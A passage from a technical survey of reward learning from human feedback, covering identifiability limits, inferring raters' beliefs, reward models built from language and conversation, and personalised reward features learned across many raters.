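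The paper then argues that the sensible pair is much longer, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is. For instance, irrelevant numbers can raise the price people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the paper presents this argument as a conjecture, and there is a reason to doubt it. The shortest way to describe someone's behaviour might be to describe a person with certain wants, beliefs and biases. The degenerate pairs would then be a little longer than the sensible one, since they would have to contain that description. Even a small difference could matter, because the usual way of weighting explanations by length halves the probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make an explanation about a thousand times less likely.

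That reply might rule out the indifferent planner, but not the reversed signs. A program that picks the action with the lowest cost is as short as one that picks the action with the highest reward, so simplicity gives no reason to think that Elfie's rater wants her safe.

### Ambiguities that remain with a rational rater

Even if the rater is rational and knows exactly how the world works, their reward function isn't fully identifiable. As with Carla's weights, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

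A less obvious ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Give each situation s any number h(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + γ × h(next situation) − h(current situation)

Suppose Elfie is five steps from the cookie on safe ground, γ is 1, and each tile's potential is −2 times its distance from the cookie. A step towards the cookie raises the potential by 2, so its reward changes from −1 to +1. A step away lowers the potential by 2, so its reward changes from −1 to −3.

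| Route | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps forward | −5 + 10 = 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| One step back, then six forward | −7 + 10 = 3 | −3 + 6 + 10 = 13 |

Both totals rise by 10. The gains and losses of potential cancel out, leaving only the difference between the end and the start, which is the same for every route to the cookie. The shaped version seems to describe someone who enjoys progress and hates retreat, and the original describes someone who just wants the cookie soon. Comparisons of complete routes can't distinguish these two people. Shaping also creates no loops that gain points, as people's praise did for the dog in the garden, because a step back and a step forward lose 2 points in total under either version.

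Whether shorter clips would help depends on how the rater judges them. Suppose the rater compares a clip of a step forward with a clip of a step back from the same tile. A rater who judges by partial return is indifferent under the original rewards, since each step has a reward of −1, but prefers the step forward under the shaped rewards. A rater who judges by regret prefers the step forward by 2 points under both sets of rewards, so no comparison by this rater will reveal the shaping.

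Only some of these ambiguities matter when a person or an agent enters a new environment. Rescaling never changes which action is best. Shaping doesn't either, provided the reward depends on where each step leads. But a method might instead attach the extra reward to an action, such as 1 point for moving right, because that used to lead to the cookie. If the cookie is on the left in the new environment, the agent will walk away from it.

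Confusing a dislike of edges with a fear of slipping matters as soon as the ground changes or the rater learns more about it. If someone lays a non-slip surface, only the rater who feared slipping will stop asking for detours. The degenerate pairs, however, all predict the same actions in the new environment, because each contains the person's complete behaviour. They cause trouble when an agent takes the reward function without the planner and tries to maximise it.

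### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to make normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people that can't come from observation alone. A few modest ones rule out a lot. If nobody wants Elfie to fall, we can rule out the reversed pair. If people mostly choose what they believe is best, we can also rule out the indifferent and anti-rational planners. And if a reward function has to be a weighted sum of a few features, such as steps and edge tiles, it can't just give 1 point for whatever this person does.

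Most of the methods covered so far already make such assumptions through their choice of features and feedback model, so the theorem doesn't show that they fail. It does show that part of every answer comes from the assumptions. Finding assumptions that everyone accepts would also be hard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

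General assumptions also don't help with the edge-tile problem. The rater who dislikes edges and the one who fears slipping are both rational and both want reasonable things, so telling them apart requires assumptions or evidence specifically about their beliefs.

Researchers can try to learn some of people's biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested methods for this on simulated people with various biases. A prediction test measured how well the inferred planner and reward function together predicted the simulated person's actions after the walls of a grid had moved. A reward test measured how much true reward an ideal planner collected using only the inferred reward function. If the inferred reward function were the negative of the true one and the inferred planner sought low reward, the pair would pass the prediction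 test but fail the reward test. However, the reward test requires the true reward function, which researchers know only in simulations or when they assign the goal themselves.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) treats a rater's beliefs as another unknown to estimate from the scores. Its method, GeReL, assumes that raters imagine how the robot should behave, based on what they want and what they believe its actions do. The expected score is the highest possible score times the geometric mean of the probabilities that this imagined behaviour gives to the robot's actual actions. If the rater would have chosen the robot's two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √0.36 = 0.6, so a run marked out of 10 should get about 6. GeReL starts with a rough guess at the reward weights and the beliefs, then adjusts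 both until the predicted scores are close to the real ones.

In one simulation, the rater wrongly believed that a robot's up and down commands were swapped. A rater who wanted the robot at the top of a grid would therefore give high marks to the command that took it to the bottom. Standard methods, which assumed that the rater knew the commands, inferred roughly the opposite of the true preferences. GeReL recovered the right pattern. The distance between its estimates and the true rewards was 12.2, compared with 26.7 for a version of the same method that assumed correct beliefs.

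GeReL could succeed there because a rater's beliefs about commands and their goal for the robot affect feedback differently in different parts of the grid. Suppose the rater wants the robot in the top left corner and thinks "down" moves it up. Once the robot is in the top row, they see no further point in "down" and favour "left". A rater with correct beliefs who wants the robot in the bottom left corner would still approve of "down" in that row.

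The edge-tile example has no such clue, because the dislike and the fear concern the same tile. Joint inference would divide the total according to the researcher's prior guesses. Suppose the feedback shows that e + 100p is 8, and the researcher expected e to be 0 and 100p to be 3, so the total is 5 points higher than expected. If the researcher was twice as unsure about the fear as about the dislike (standard deviations of 2 and 1), Bayes' rule assigns 4 of those points to fear and 1 to dislike, so e is 1 and the believed chance of slipping is 7%. If the researcher was instead twice as unsure about the dislike, the same feedback implies that e is 4 and the chance is 4%.

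Gong and Zhang acknowledge that their approach leaves the solution non-unique and makes this problem worse by adding an unknown. They also argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only when the planner itself is unknown. If researchers know how wants and beliefs combine to produce a score, the scores do limit which wants and beliefs are possible. That is correct, but Gong and Zhang supply this knowledge by assuming a geometric-mean formula, which is the kind of assumption about people that the theorem shows is needed.

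They also tested GeReL on people. Online workers scored seven runs by a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but might make it spill. One group saw a wheeled robot and the other saw a humanoid, with 12 usable participants in each group. Before scoring, the humanoid group rated spilling while holding the umbrella as more likely than the wheeled-robot group did (3.58 compared with 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83). GeReL recovered both differences from the scores alone. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct reversed the difference in how much the groups cared about wetness.

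This is a better test than most because it compares the results with people's own answers, but it is small. GeReL had to get the direction of two differences right, which guessing would do a quarter of the time. Caring whether a robot gets wet also depends partly on beliefs. People may have thought that rain was more likely to damage the humanoid, or that the humanoid would cost more to repair, but nobody asked them about this.

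*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) separates the two problems by learning a person's beliefs first. It starts with tasks where the person's goal is known, so odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs about the world. It then uses what it learned about those beliefs to interpret behaviour when the goal is unknown. In simulations, this recovered accurate rewards from demonstrations based on mistaken beliefs, where the standard method failed. The researcher could first tell Elfie's raters to count only steps and falls. The detours they accept would then show how likely they think a slip is. The approach works if the raters follow the assigned goal and keep the same beliefs when they return to their own goals.

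### Asking raters or correcting them

The simplest way to find out what someone believes is to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why this would help. Alice has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. If she trusts the odds, she expects to win and presumably wants the money, but if she trusts Bob's manner, she expects to lose and may be trying to flatter him by letting him win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet her call is consistent with both. We could tell them apart by knowing which outcome she expected, or by watching her play a game where she could see Bob's cards.

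Raters' answers would have to be very precise to solve the edge-tile problem. If a rater's choices show that e + 100p is about 7, an answer of 3% implies a dislike of 4 points, and 6% implies a dislike of 1. People rarely have such exact opinions about small risks. A rating from 1 to 5 is coarser still, and in the trial it accounted for only a third to about half of the messages' effect on feedback. Still, a rough answer could distinguish someone who thinks the edge is perfectly safe from someone who thinks a fall is likely.

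Researchers who know the truth can correct raters before asking for feedback. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limits, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. The elf trial partly supports this, since a few lines of text changed beliefs a lot, even when the map's appearance suggested the opposite. But such a message can also change feedback in ways that the trial's measure of belief doesn't explain.

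Waiting for people to learn from experience is less reliable. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the agent try the action that would prove them wrong. If Elfie always avoids the edge, nobody finds out that it is safe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who does learn. If the person's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find out what is best for them. But no method can guarantee finding the rewards, because someone who settles on the best action needn't reveal how much better it is than the others. If the person's estimates approach the truth but their choices stay noisy in the standard way, the observer can recover the rewards too, by using the frequency of mistakes to estimate the size of the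 differences. Both guarantees assume that the person eventually overcomes their errors, which the overcautious rater might not do.

### Changing the environment

Feedback from a single environment can leave reward weights undetermined even when the teacher makes no mistakes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each comparison or correction implies that one trajectory's feature totals are worth at least as much as another's. If some combination of features never varies in one environment but does in another, even unlimited feedback from the first can't rule out some wrong weights that feedback from the second would. For example, if every edge tile on a map is icy and every icy tile is at an edge, feedback on that map can reveal the combined penalty for ice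 and edges but not how to split it. Feedback on a second map with dry edges can separate the two penalties.

Larian and colleagues designed an algorithm that picks a few environments which together expose as many of these differences as possible, then picks the most informative feedback within them. They generated 50 grid worlds with the same rewards but different layouts, and held back ten for testing. Agents taught this way made no serious mistakes in the held-out worlds, while agents taught with the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen examples did noticeably worse. Results were similar in a second set of worlds with lava. The algorithm needed feedback from only about 4 to 12 worlds on average, depending on the task and the kind of feedback.

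However, the teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true rewards and exactly how each training world worked. This matters in the lava worlds, where the true rewards include a penalty of 2 for standing next to lava. Every move there has a predictable outcome, so nobody can slip. If the teacher avoids a tile beside the lava, the learner can safely attribute this to dislike, but it couldn't do so with a human who wrongly thought the ground was slippery.

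Changing the environment can still help with false beliefs if the change affects the belief in a known way. Suppose a rater accepts a six-step detour around an edge tile. The researcher then adds a railing that makes falling impossible, and the rater refuses even a two-step detour. Their dislike of edges is therefore below 2 points. Fear of falling must have accounted for more than 4 of the original 6 points, so they put the chance of a fall above 4%. This assumes the rater trusts the railing and dislikes a railed edge as much as an open one. The reversed pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would predict the same answers on both maps, so the researcher must also assume that the rater wants Elfie to arrive safely.

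Shaheen and colleagues' two messages changed people's beliefs much as a railing would, but each person read only one. If the same people judged similar maps after each message, any caution they still showed when they believed the ground was stable would give a rough estimate of how much each of them dislikes edges.

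## Asking people to explain: reward models built from words

A rater who sends Elfie on a detour could say, "I'm afraid she'll slip." This would let the researcher distinguish fear of a fall from dislike of edges, which more detours on the same ground can't do. The rater might also mention a feature the researcher never thought to list. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes natural-language feedback as an emerging source of supervision for agents built on language models. But remarks need a feedback model as much as scores do, because people leave things out, and some have no view until somebody asks.

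### A remark as a score with a target

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, split each remark into its sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, and the features it refers to. The sentiment then takes the place of a number on a slider:

sentiment = w · f + error

Here w stands for the speaker's weights and f for how much the remark concerns each feature. How to find f depends on the kind of remark. "Not a good move" refers to whatever the agent just did, "Top left would have been better" refers to something it could have done, and "The light-blue squares are high valued" names the feature directly.

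These remarks come from a game in which a robot collects coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Suppose the robot collects one pink triangle and one yellow square, and the teacher writes "Not a good move". The researchers' software gives this a sentiment of −10. Half of the remark concerns pink triangles and half concerns yellow squares, so the two weights should average about −10. The regression has no reason to treat them differently and estimates −9.6 for each. (It starts from the assumption that weights are near zero, which pulls the estimates slightly towards zero.)

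The teacher then adds "Yellow squares are bad", which has a sentiment of −16. The estimate for yellow squares falls to −15.8, and the one for pink triangles rises to −3.9, because the yellow square now accounts for most of the first complaint. With scores alone, the robot would have needed another run to separate the two.

No object in the game is worth less than −10, so the −15.8 comes from the strength of the word "bad". If one teacher writes "excellent" where another writes "fine", the first will seem to want the same thing more. Differences in word choice therefore cause the same problem as differences in how people use a rating scale.

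Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of online workers play ten rounds each. The learner steered the robot for eight seconds, and the teacher, who could see what each object was worth, then sent chat messages. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and references to other actions in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

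The researchers then paired 148 new people with artificial learners. The basic regression averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on the first group's messages averaged 35.0%. A "pragmatic" version of the regression reached 42.8%, close to the human learners' 44.3%, although the humans could also see their scores.

The pragmatic version adds two assumptions about what people leave unsaid. A remark with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", counts as praise. After each remark, the method lowers the weights of features the teacher didn't mention. These assumptions helped most with descriptions. With them, learners given only descriptions from many teachers scored 58.2% on a set of test levels, compared with 40.6% without them.

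The robot played better, but the weights themselves may be less accurate. Lowering the weight of anything unmentioned works when a player has eight seconds and needs to know what to grab. But a homeowner who complains about spilled coffee hasn't criticised everything else the robot did. How to interpret what someone leaves unmentioned depends on the person and the task, as with the dog trainers' silences.

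### Reasons for a choice

In the next method, people compare two options and also say which features decided their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024; a different Peng from the dog-training studies) uses this feedback in two ways. First, people say which option is better on each feature, and the method fits a Bradley–Terry model to these answers along with the overall choice. Second, the method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap the two options' values on that feature and assume the person would still choose the same way.

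Suppose a person prefers a mushroom with feature values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2) and says that only the first feature mattered. The method swaps the second feature's values to add an invented comparison, in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If two mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions one, there are 31 ways to swap the other five, so one answer becomes 32 comparisons.

The swaps can mislead when an explanation leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Ana and Ben, from the kitchen example, compare a run that took 20 seconds and spilled nothing with one that took 40 seconds and had one spill. Both choose the first run and say, "It was faster." The method swaps the spills and infers that both would choose a 20-second run with a spill over a clean 40-second run. This is true of Ana, whose formula scores these runs 65 and 50. But Ben's formula scores them 70 and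 75, so he would choose the clean run. He left out the spill, perhaps because he thought it too obvious to mention.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 online workers, 12 for each type of question. The workers learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a reward function they were given, then answered 30 questions. Models trained on comparisons, feature judgements and descriptions together identified the best mushrooms after fewer examples than models trained on comparisons alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered.

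The group that gave descriptions didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration, or take significantly longer, than the group that only made comparisons. People who judged every feature but wrote no descriptions did find the task harder and took longer, although they had less to do. With 12 people per group, chance differences between the groups could easily explain this.

These workers were shown a reward function that indicated which features counted, so leaving out a feature was good evidence that it didn't matter. The study shows that people can put weights they are given into words, but it can't show how completely they would explain their own.

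### A conversation as a reward function

The method in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) requires more from the rater but makes fewer assumptions about features. A language model talks to a person about an agent's behaviour, and the conversation then serves as that person's reward function.

The person first names a value, such as respect. The system groups a large pool of recorded clips by similarity and selects the clip nearest the centre of each group, so that a handful of clips can cover very different behaviour. The person watches each selected clip and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.

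The language model reads these explanations, together with a text version of each clip, then guesses which features the person is using and suggests others. For example, it might say that the person seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up litter or stealing apples matters too. The person replies, and can explain the first clips again if their view has changed.

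Next, the system looks for clips it can't yet judge. For each clip in a second pool, the language model gives a probability to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful", and

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The person explains the most uncertain clip, and the system adds the explanation to the conversation. This can repeat until no clip is too uncertain. To save time, the studies allowed only one pass through each stage.

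The language model, called a verbal reward model, judges a new clip by reading the whole conversation and answering yes or no. It has no list of weights, so to find out how many seconds Ana would give up to avoid a spill, we would have to show it many different runs and see where its answer changes. But it can follow rules that a weighted sum of preset features would miss, such as "entering a neighbour's orchard is fine if they entered yours first".

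### Respect in an orchard, and a car without brakes

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent was respectful as it moved around a grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. In the second, nine people decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when either choice would harm someone. After the conversation, everyone labelled the same 50 examples. The researchers used 30 of each person's labels to train ordinary neural networks and kept the other 20 for testing.

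They also tested a version of the verbal reward model without the reflective dialogue. According to the earlier paper on these studies, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), this version used only what the same person had said before reflecting.

| Reward model | Data from each person | Respect | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, with reflection | 4 or 6 examples and a conversation | 68% | 65% |
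| Verbal, without reflection | explanations given before reflecting | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person | 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 30 labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would give 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points for respect (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 for driving (4 to 27). With 20 test examples per person, 12 points means two or three more correct answers. Accuracy rose in both studies, but the result for driving is much less certain (p = 0.05).

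For respect, four clips and a conversation did better than 30 labels but took longer. The conversation lasted 16 minutes on average, while labelling 50 clips took under 14, so 30 labels would take about eight. The verbal method needs fewer examples, which matters when they are scarce, but it didn't save the rater time in this study.

For driving, the networks trained on 30 labels clearly outperformed the verbal model, but they had the advantage of receiving each scenario as 26 relevant numbers, such as how many children each option would harm. When the networks worked from images, the personal ones scored 67%, about the same as the verbal model. Conversation seems most useful when nobody has listed the right features beforehand. The two papers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old, and a current language model might make better use of the same conversations.

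People used 12 different features to judge respect. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Only one pair used exactly the same set. On average, two people shared 36% of the features that either of them used for respect, and 46% for driving. Agreement on the labels was 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for driving, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

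Blair and colleagues conclude that people mean different things by respect, and that their disagreement isn't just noise. The explanations support this, since someone who mentions tit for tat and someone who mentions only boundaries are using different rules. The researchers also explained the game thoroughly so that people wouldn't disagree because of mistaken beliefs about it. Some mistaken beliefs may have remained, because one of the 12 features was whether the agent did the job the participant thought it was supposed to do.

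Their other argument is weaker. They point out that the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, despite having 21 times as much data as each personal network. But people agreed with each other more often than chance, so a model that had learned the majority view should have beaten guessing. The pooled network must have done badly partly because it failed to learn. Nobody labelled the same clip twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise, or how close 68% is to the highest possible accuracy.

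### Preferences that form during the conversation

In interviews, many participants in the respect study said they started with a simple definition and then widened it. Some said the system's suggestions had made them think again. Seven of the 21 went back and explained the first clips again. Blair and colleagues consider this a strength because they expect people to construct their preferences by reflecting on them.

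It also makes the 9-point gain harder to interpret. The test labels came after the conversation, while the version without reflection used only remarks from before it. If the conversation changed someone's definition of respect, the full transcript would predict the new labels better even if the early remarks had described the old definition perfectly. Reflection may also have clarified opinions that didn't change. The driving study suggests this, because only one of the nine people re-explained their examples and reflection still seemed to help, but nine people are too few to be sure.

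A preference can also be missing at first because the person needs help before they can say what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. Everybody needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This fits the idea that people often need such help, but the researchers counted any written preference, and some people may have written one only because they had been asked twice.

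A shopper who learns how a fabric feels may discover a preference that follows from things they already cared about, such as comfort. Any accurate explanation should then lead to about the same answer. But if a person's idea of respect depends on whether the language model happened to suggest litter or personal space, the system has helped create the preference it measures.

Researchers could test this by having people label clips before and after the conversation, and randomly varying which features the model suggests. If people's labels after the conversation follow the suggestions they received, the suggestions are shaping their views. Labels from a few weeks later would show whether the new views last.

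### How well people know their own weights

Even someone with settled preferences may describe them wrongly. An influential view in psychology holds that people mostly make up explanations for their choices afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this by having people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each with nine features such as size or plot quality. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to their choices.

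The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Many people had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these people were excluded. People also knew their own weights better than did observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This suggests that people weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

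So asking raters what matters to them is reasonable. But people were worse at reporting how they had combined the features. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified their whole method, such as whether they had weighed everything or relied on a single feature. This is a concern for verbal reward models because most people in both of Blair and colleagues' studies combined features through priorities and conditions.

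The conditions also made accurate reporting easier, because people had a list of the features, knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, and reported their weights straight afterwards. Individual accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted a person's accuracy, including how much insight people thought they had. A researcher therefore can't find the reliable raters by asking people how well they know themselves, but can check each person's explanation against their choices.

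When people's explanations and choices disagree, the choices aren't automatically right. Someone who says that location matters most but keeps choosing the biggest home may be wrong about their weights, or they may be describing the choices they wish they had made, which could be a better guide for an agent acting on their behalf.

In Blair and colleagues' studies, most people felt they could explain their decisions, although one person relied on "vibes" for a few of the hardest driving cases. The verbal model's errors could come from poor explanations, inconsistent labels or the language model misreading the explanations. Having human readers predict each person's labels from the transcripts would help to separate these causes. If the readers did much better than the model, the explanation was good enough and the model had misread it.

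### Gaps that the language model fills

Four clips and a short conversation can't cover everything an agent might do, but the language model still produces a judgment for every clip. When the transcript contains nothing relevant, that judgment must be based on something else, such as ideas about respect that the model learned in training. Because people partly agree about respect, those ideas would often give the right answer and make the model look better at understanding the individual than it is.

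Blair and colleagues don't report testing the model with an empty transcript or using one person's transcript to predict another person's labels. Either test would be easy to run on their existing data. If swapping the transcripts barely lowered accuracy, the model would mostly be applying a general idea of respect. The improvement from reflection shows that the extra conversation made a difference, but not how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the person.

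The researchers also didn't train an agent on any of these reward models. Mistakes in a reward model would matter more during training, because an agent that tries many kinds of behaviour may reach situations the conversation didn't cover, where its reward would depend on the language model's guesses.

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model should therefore conduct the conversation but not serve as the model of what the person wants. Their system keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. When someone types a sentence, the language model scores how it bears on each feature, and the system raises the probability of the candidates that fit. After "I love volatility", for example, candidates with a high tolerance for risk become more probable. Answers to comparisons update the same candidates.

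This method follows the approach of Sumers and colleagues but uses a language model instead of their word lists. An expert can inspect and correct the weights, which is much harder to do with a judgment drawn from a transcript. But the language model still determines what each sentence is about, and it can misread one. In tests where all the investors were simulated, the system made better early investment recommendations than language models alone.

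Explicit weights also leave gaps, which Tiwari and colleagues fill with survey data about investors, so that a new user starts with the typical preferences of similar people. Someone who owns cryptocurrency might start with a high estimated risk tolerance before saying anything about risk. That assumption is at least visible, and the person's own answers can override it.

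## Pooling many raters: shared features, personal weights

Other methods rely more on pooled data than GUIDE does. They use many people's comparisons to learn which features people judge by, then fit only a short list of weights to each new person. Researchers don't have to choose the features beforehand, but the learned features have no names, which makes the weights hard to interpret. Nearly all the behaviour rated in these studies is text written by language models, and most of the raters are simulated. With real raters, the gains from personal weights have mostly been small or absent.

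### Learning the features, then the weights

If 51% of people prefer one chatbot answer and 49% prefer another, a single reward function for everybody can satisfy at most 51% of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward-feature model to avoid this. The model uses the same weighted sum as before, r_h(x) = w_h · φ(x), but a neural network learns the features φ.

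In the first stage, a language model reads a prompt and a response and produces a list of numbers, which are the features. Each rater in the training data has one weight per feature. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that rater h picks response y over response y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ(w_h · [φ(y) − φ(y′)])

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data must show which answers came from the same rater, though an anonymous number is enough. Nobody has to explain their choices.

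In the second stage, the researchers freeze the features, and a new person compares some pairs of responses. Only that person's weights are unknown, so the researchers can fit them with ordinary logistic regression.

Barreto's team trained a small language model on 60,829 pairs of chatbot responses. They simulated the raters using 13 measurable properties of text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its use of alliteration. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each property, always with the same strength, and chose the response with the higher total score after adding the liked properties and subtracting the disliked ones. A rater had a 70% chance of liking any given property, so two raters had a 58% chance of agreeing about it. The model was not given the 13 properties, so it learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 raters. Each rater gave about 3,200 answers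 in training.

The researchers then tested the model on 500 new simulated people:

| Answers from each new person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single shared model with no personalisation got 62.6% right, which was better than personal weights did when people gave five answers or fewer. One likely reason is that the method doesn't pull a new person's weights towards the group average, as partial pooling would. The result for 30 answers is less certain than the others, with a 99% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points.

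Ten answers aren't enough to determine all the likes and dislikes of one of these simulated people, since there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations and ten either-or answers can produce only 1,024 patterns. The model could still predict about 70% of a person's choices because people with similar likes mostly choose the same way.

The features had to be learned from identified raters for personal weights to help. When the researchers fitted personal weights to the shared model's features instead, accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without them. The shared model was trained only to predict the average opinion, and had apparently not kept the information needed to tell people apart.

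The paper also proves a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest when each answer comes from a different rater. Collecting more answers from the same few people can't make up for having too few raters. This applies to learning features that suit a population, but we would learn very little about any individual rater from one answer each.

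In a second test, reward models trained on human data stood in for human raters, eight in one dataset and ten in another. The researchers held out one model at a time and fitted weights to 50 of its choices. Personal weights matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But each of these reward models represents the average opinion of many people, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority.

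### Other ways to share information between people

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a more flexible method, which doesn't assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and tested it on simulated control tasks as well as text. One network, the encoder, turns a few of a person's comparisons into a short code, and a second network uses the code to predict that person's reward for a new behaviour. This method can represent more kinds of people than a weighted sum can, but it also has more to learn. It correctly predicted 61.5% of choices in a test with four simulated raters, who each judged responses by a single quality, such as honesty. When Barreto and colleagues recreated the test as closely as they could, their own model got 61.6%. Both figures are for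 raters who were already in the training data.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses shared features and personal weights, but the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. It therefore models each person as a mixture of the same basic tastes. This prevents extreme weights, but it also means one feature can't represent both people who like something and people who dislike it.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with 60 simulated people, many with opposite tastes. With a single feature, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about the same as guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%, because one feature could represent the opposite of the other. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) also lets people weight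 the same feature in opposite directions.

LoRe's published accuracies are unreliable. It seemed to predict 71% of the choices of real people who weren't in its training data, after about four answers from each, compared with 61% for a shared model. But Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen ones as ordinary text, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy in their tests fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than a reward model without personalization.

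A simpler assumption is that people fall into a few groups, each with one reward function. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) took 21 real workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into two groups. The groups' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, and a shared model predicted 52.1%. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how well the shared model did on each group.

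The groups may not be real either. In one version, the researchers described each worker by a list of eight learned numbers and scored how similar the workers' lists were, from −1 to 1. The two most extreme scores they report are 0.80 and −0.88. But 21 workers make 210 pairs, and random lists would produce, on average, about two scores at or beyond ±0.8.

In the last approach, a network receives some of a person's earlier choices together with a new question and predicts the answer directly, without fitting personal weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simplified network of this kind can remain wrong about some new people no matter how many choices it receives. This limit comes from the network, although the paper attributes it to comparisons themselves. Under the paper's assumptions, unlimited choices determine a person's weights, and logistic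 regression would find them.

The paper's remedy is to use response times as well. It assumes that people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, so they answer faster when one option is much better. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then

difference in reward = ½ × average choice / average response time

Suppose someone picks one of two options 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units of time on average. If picking that option counts as +1 and picking the other as −1, their average choice is 0.46, and the difference in reward between the options is 1. If they pick it 88% of the time, for an average choice of 0.76, and take 0.19 units, the difference is 2.

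The paper tests this on data from 42 people choosing between foods. For people who weren't in the training data, giving the network response times along with 16 earlier choices raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. However, these people were choosing food for themselves, not judging an agent. Response times also depend on how much evidence a person wants before answering, and the paper includes this difference in the person's weights.

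### The same predictions from different weights

Learned weights can be misleading even when their predictions are perfect. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning a way of mixing the features that can be undone. Replace the features φ with Aφ and each person's weights w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The rewards don't change:

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w · φ

Ana and Ben's formulas from the kitchen example illustrate this. Suppose a network learns a first feature that mixes time and spills, and a second that counts spills. The matrix A then has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1).

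| | First feature | Second feature | Ana's weights | Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | time | spills | −1 and −5 | −0.5 and −15 |
| Learned | time + 10 × spills | spills | −1 and 5 | −0.5 and −10 |

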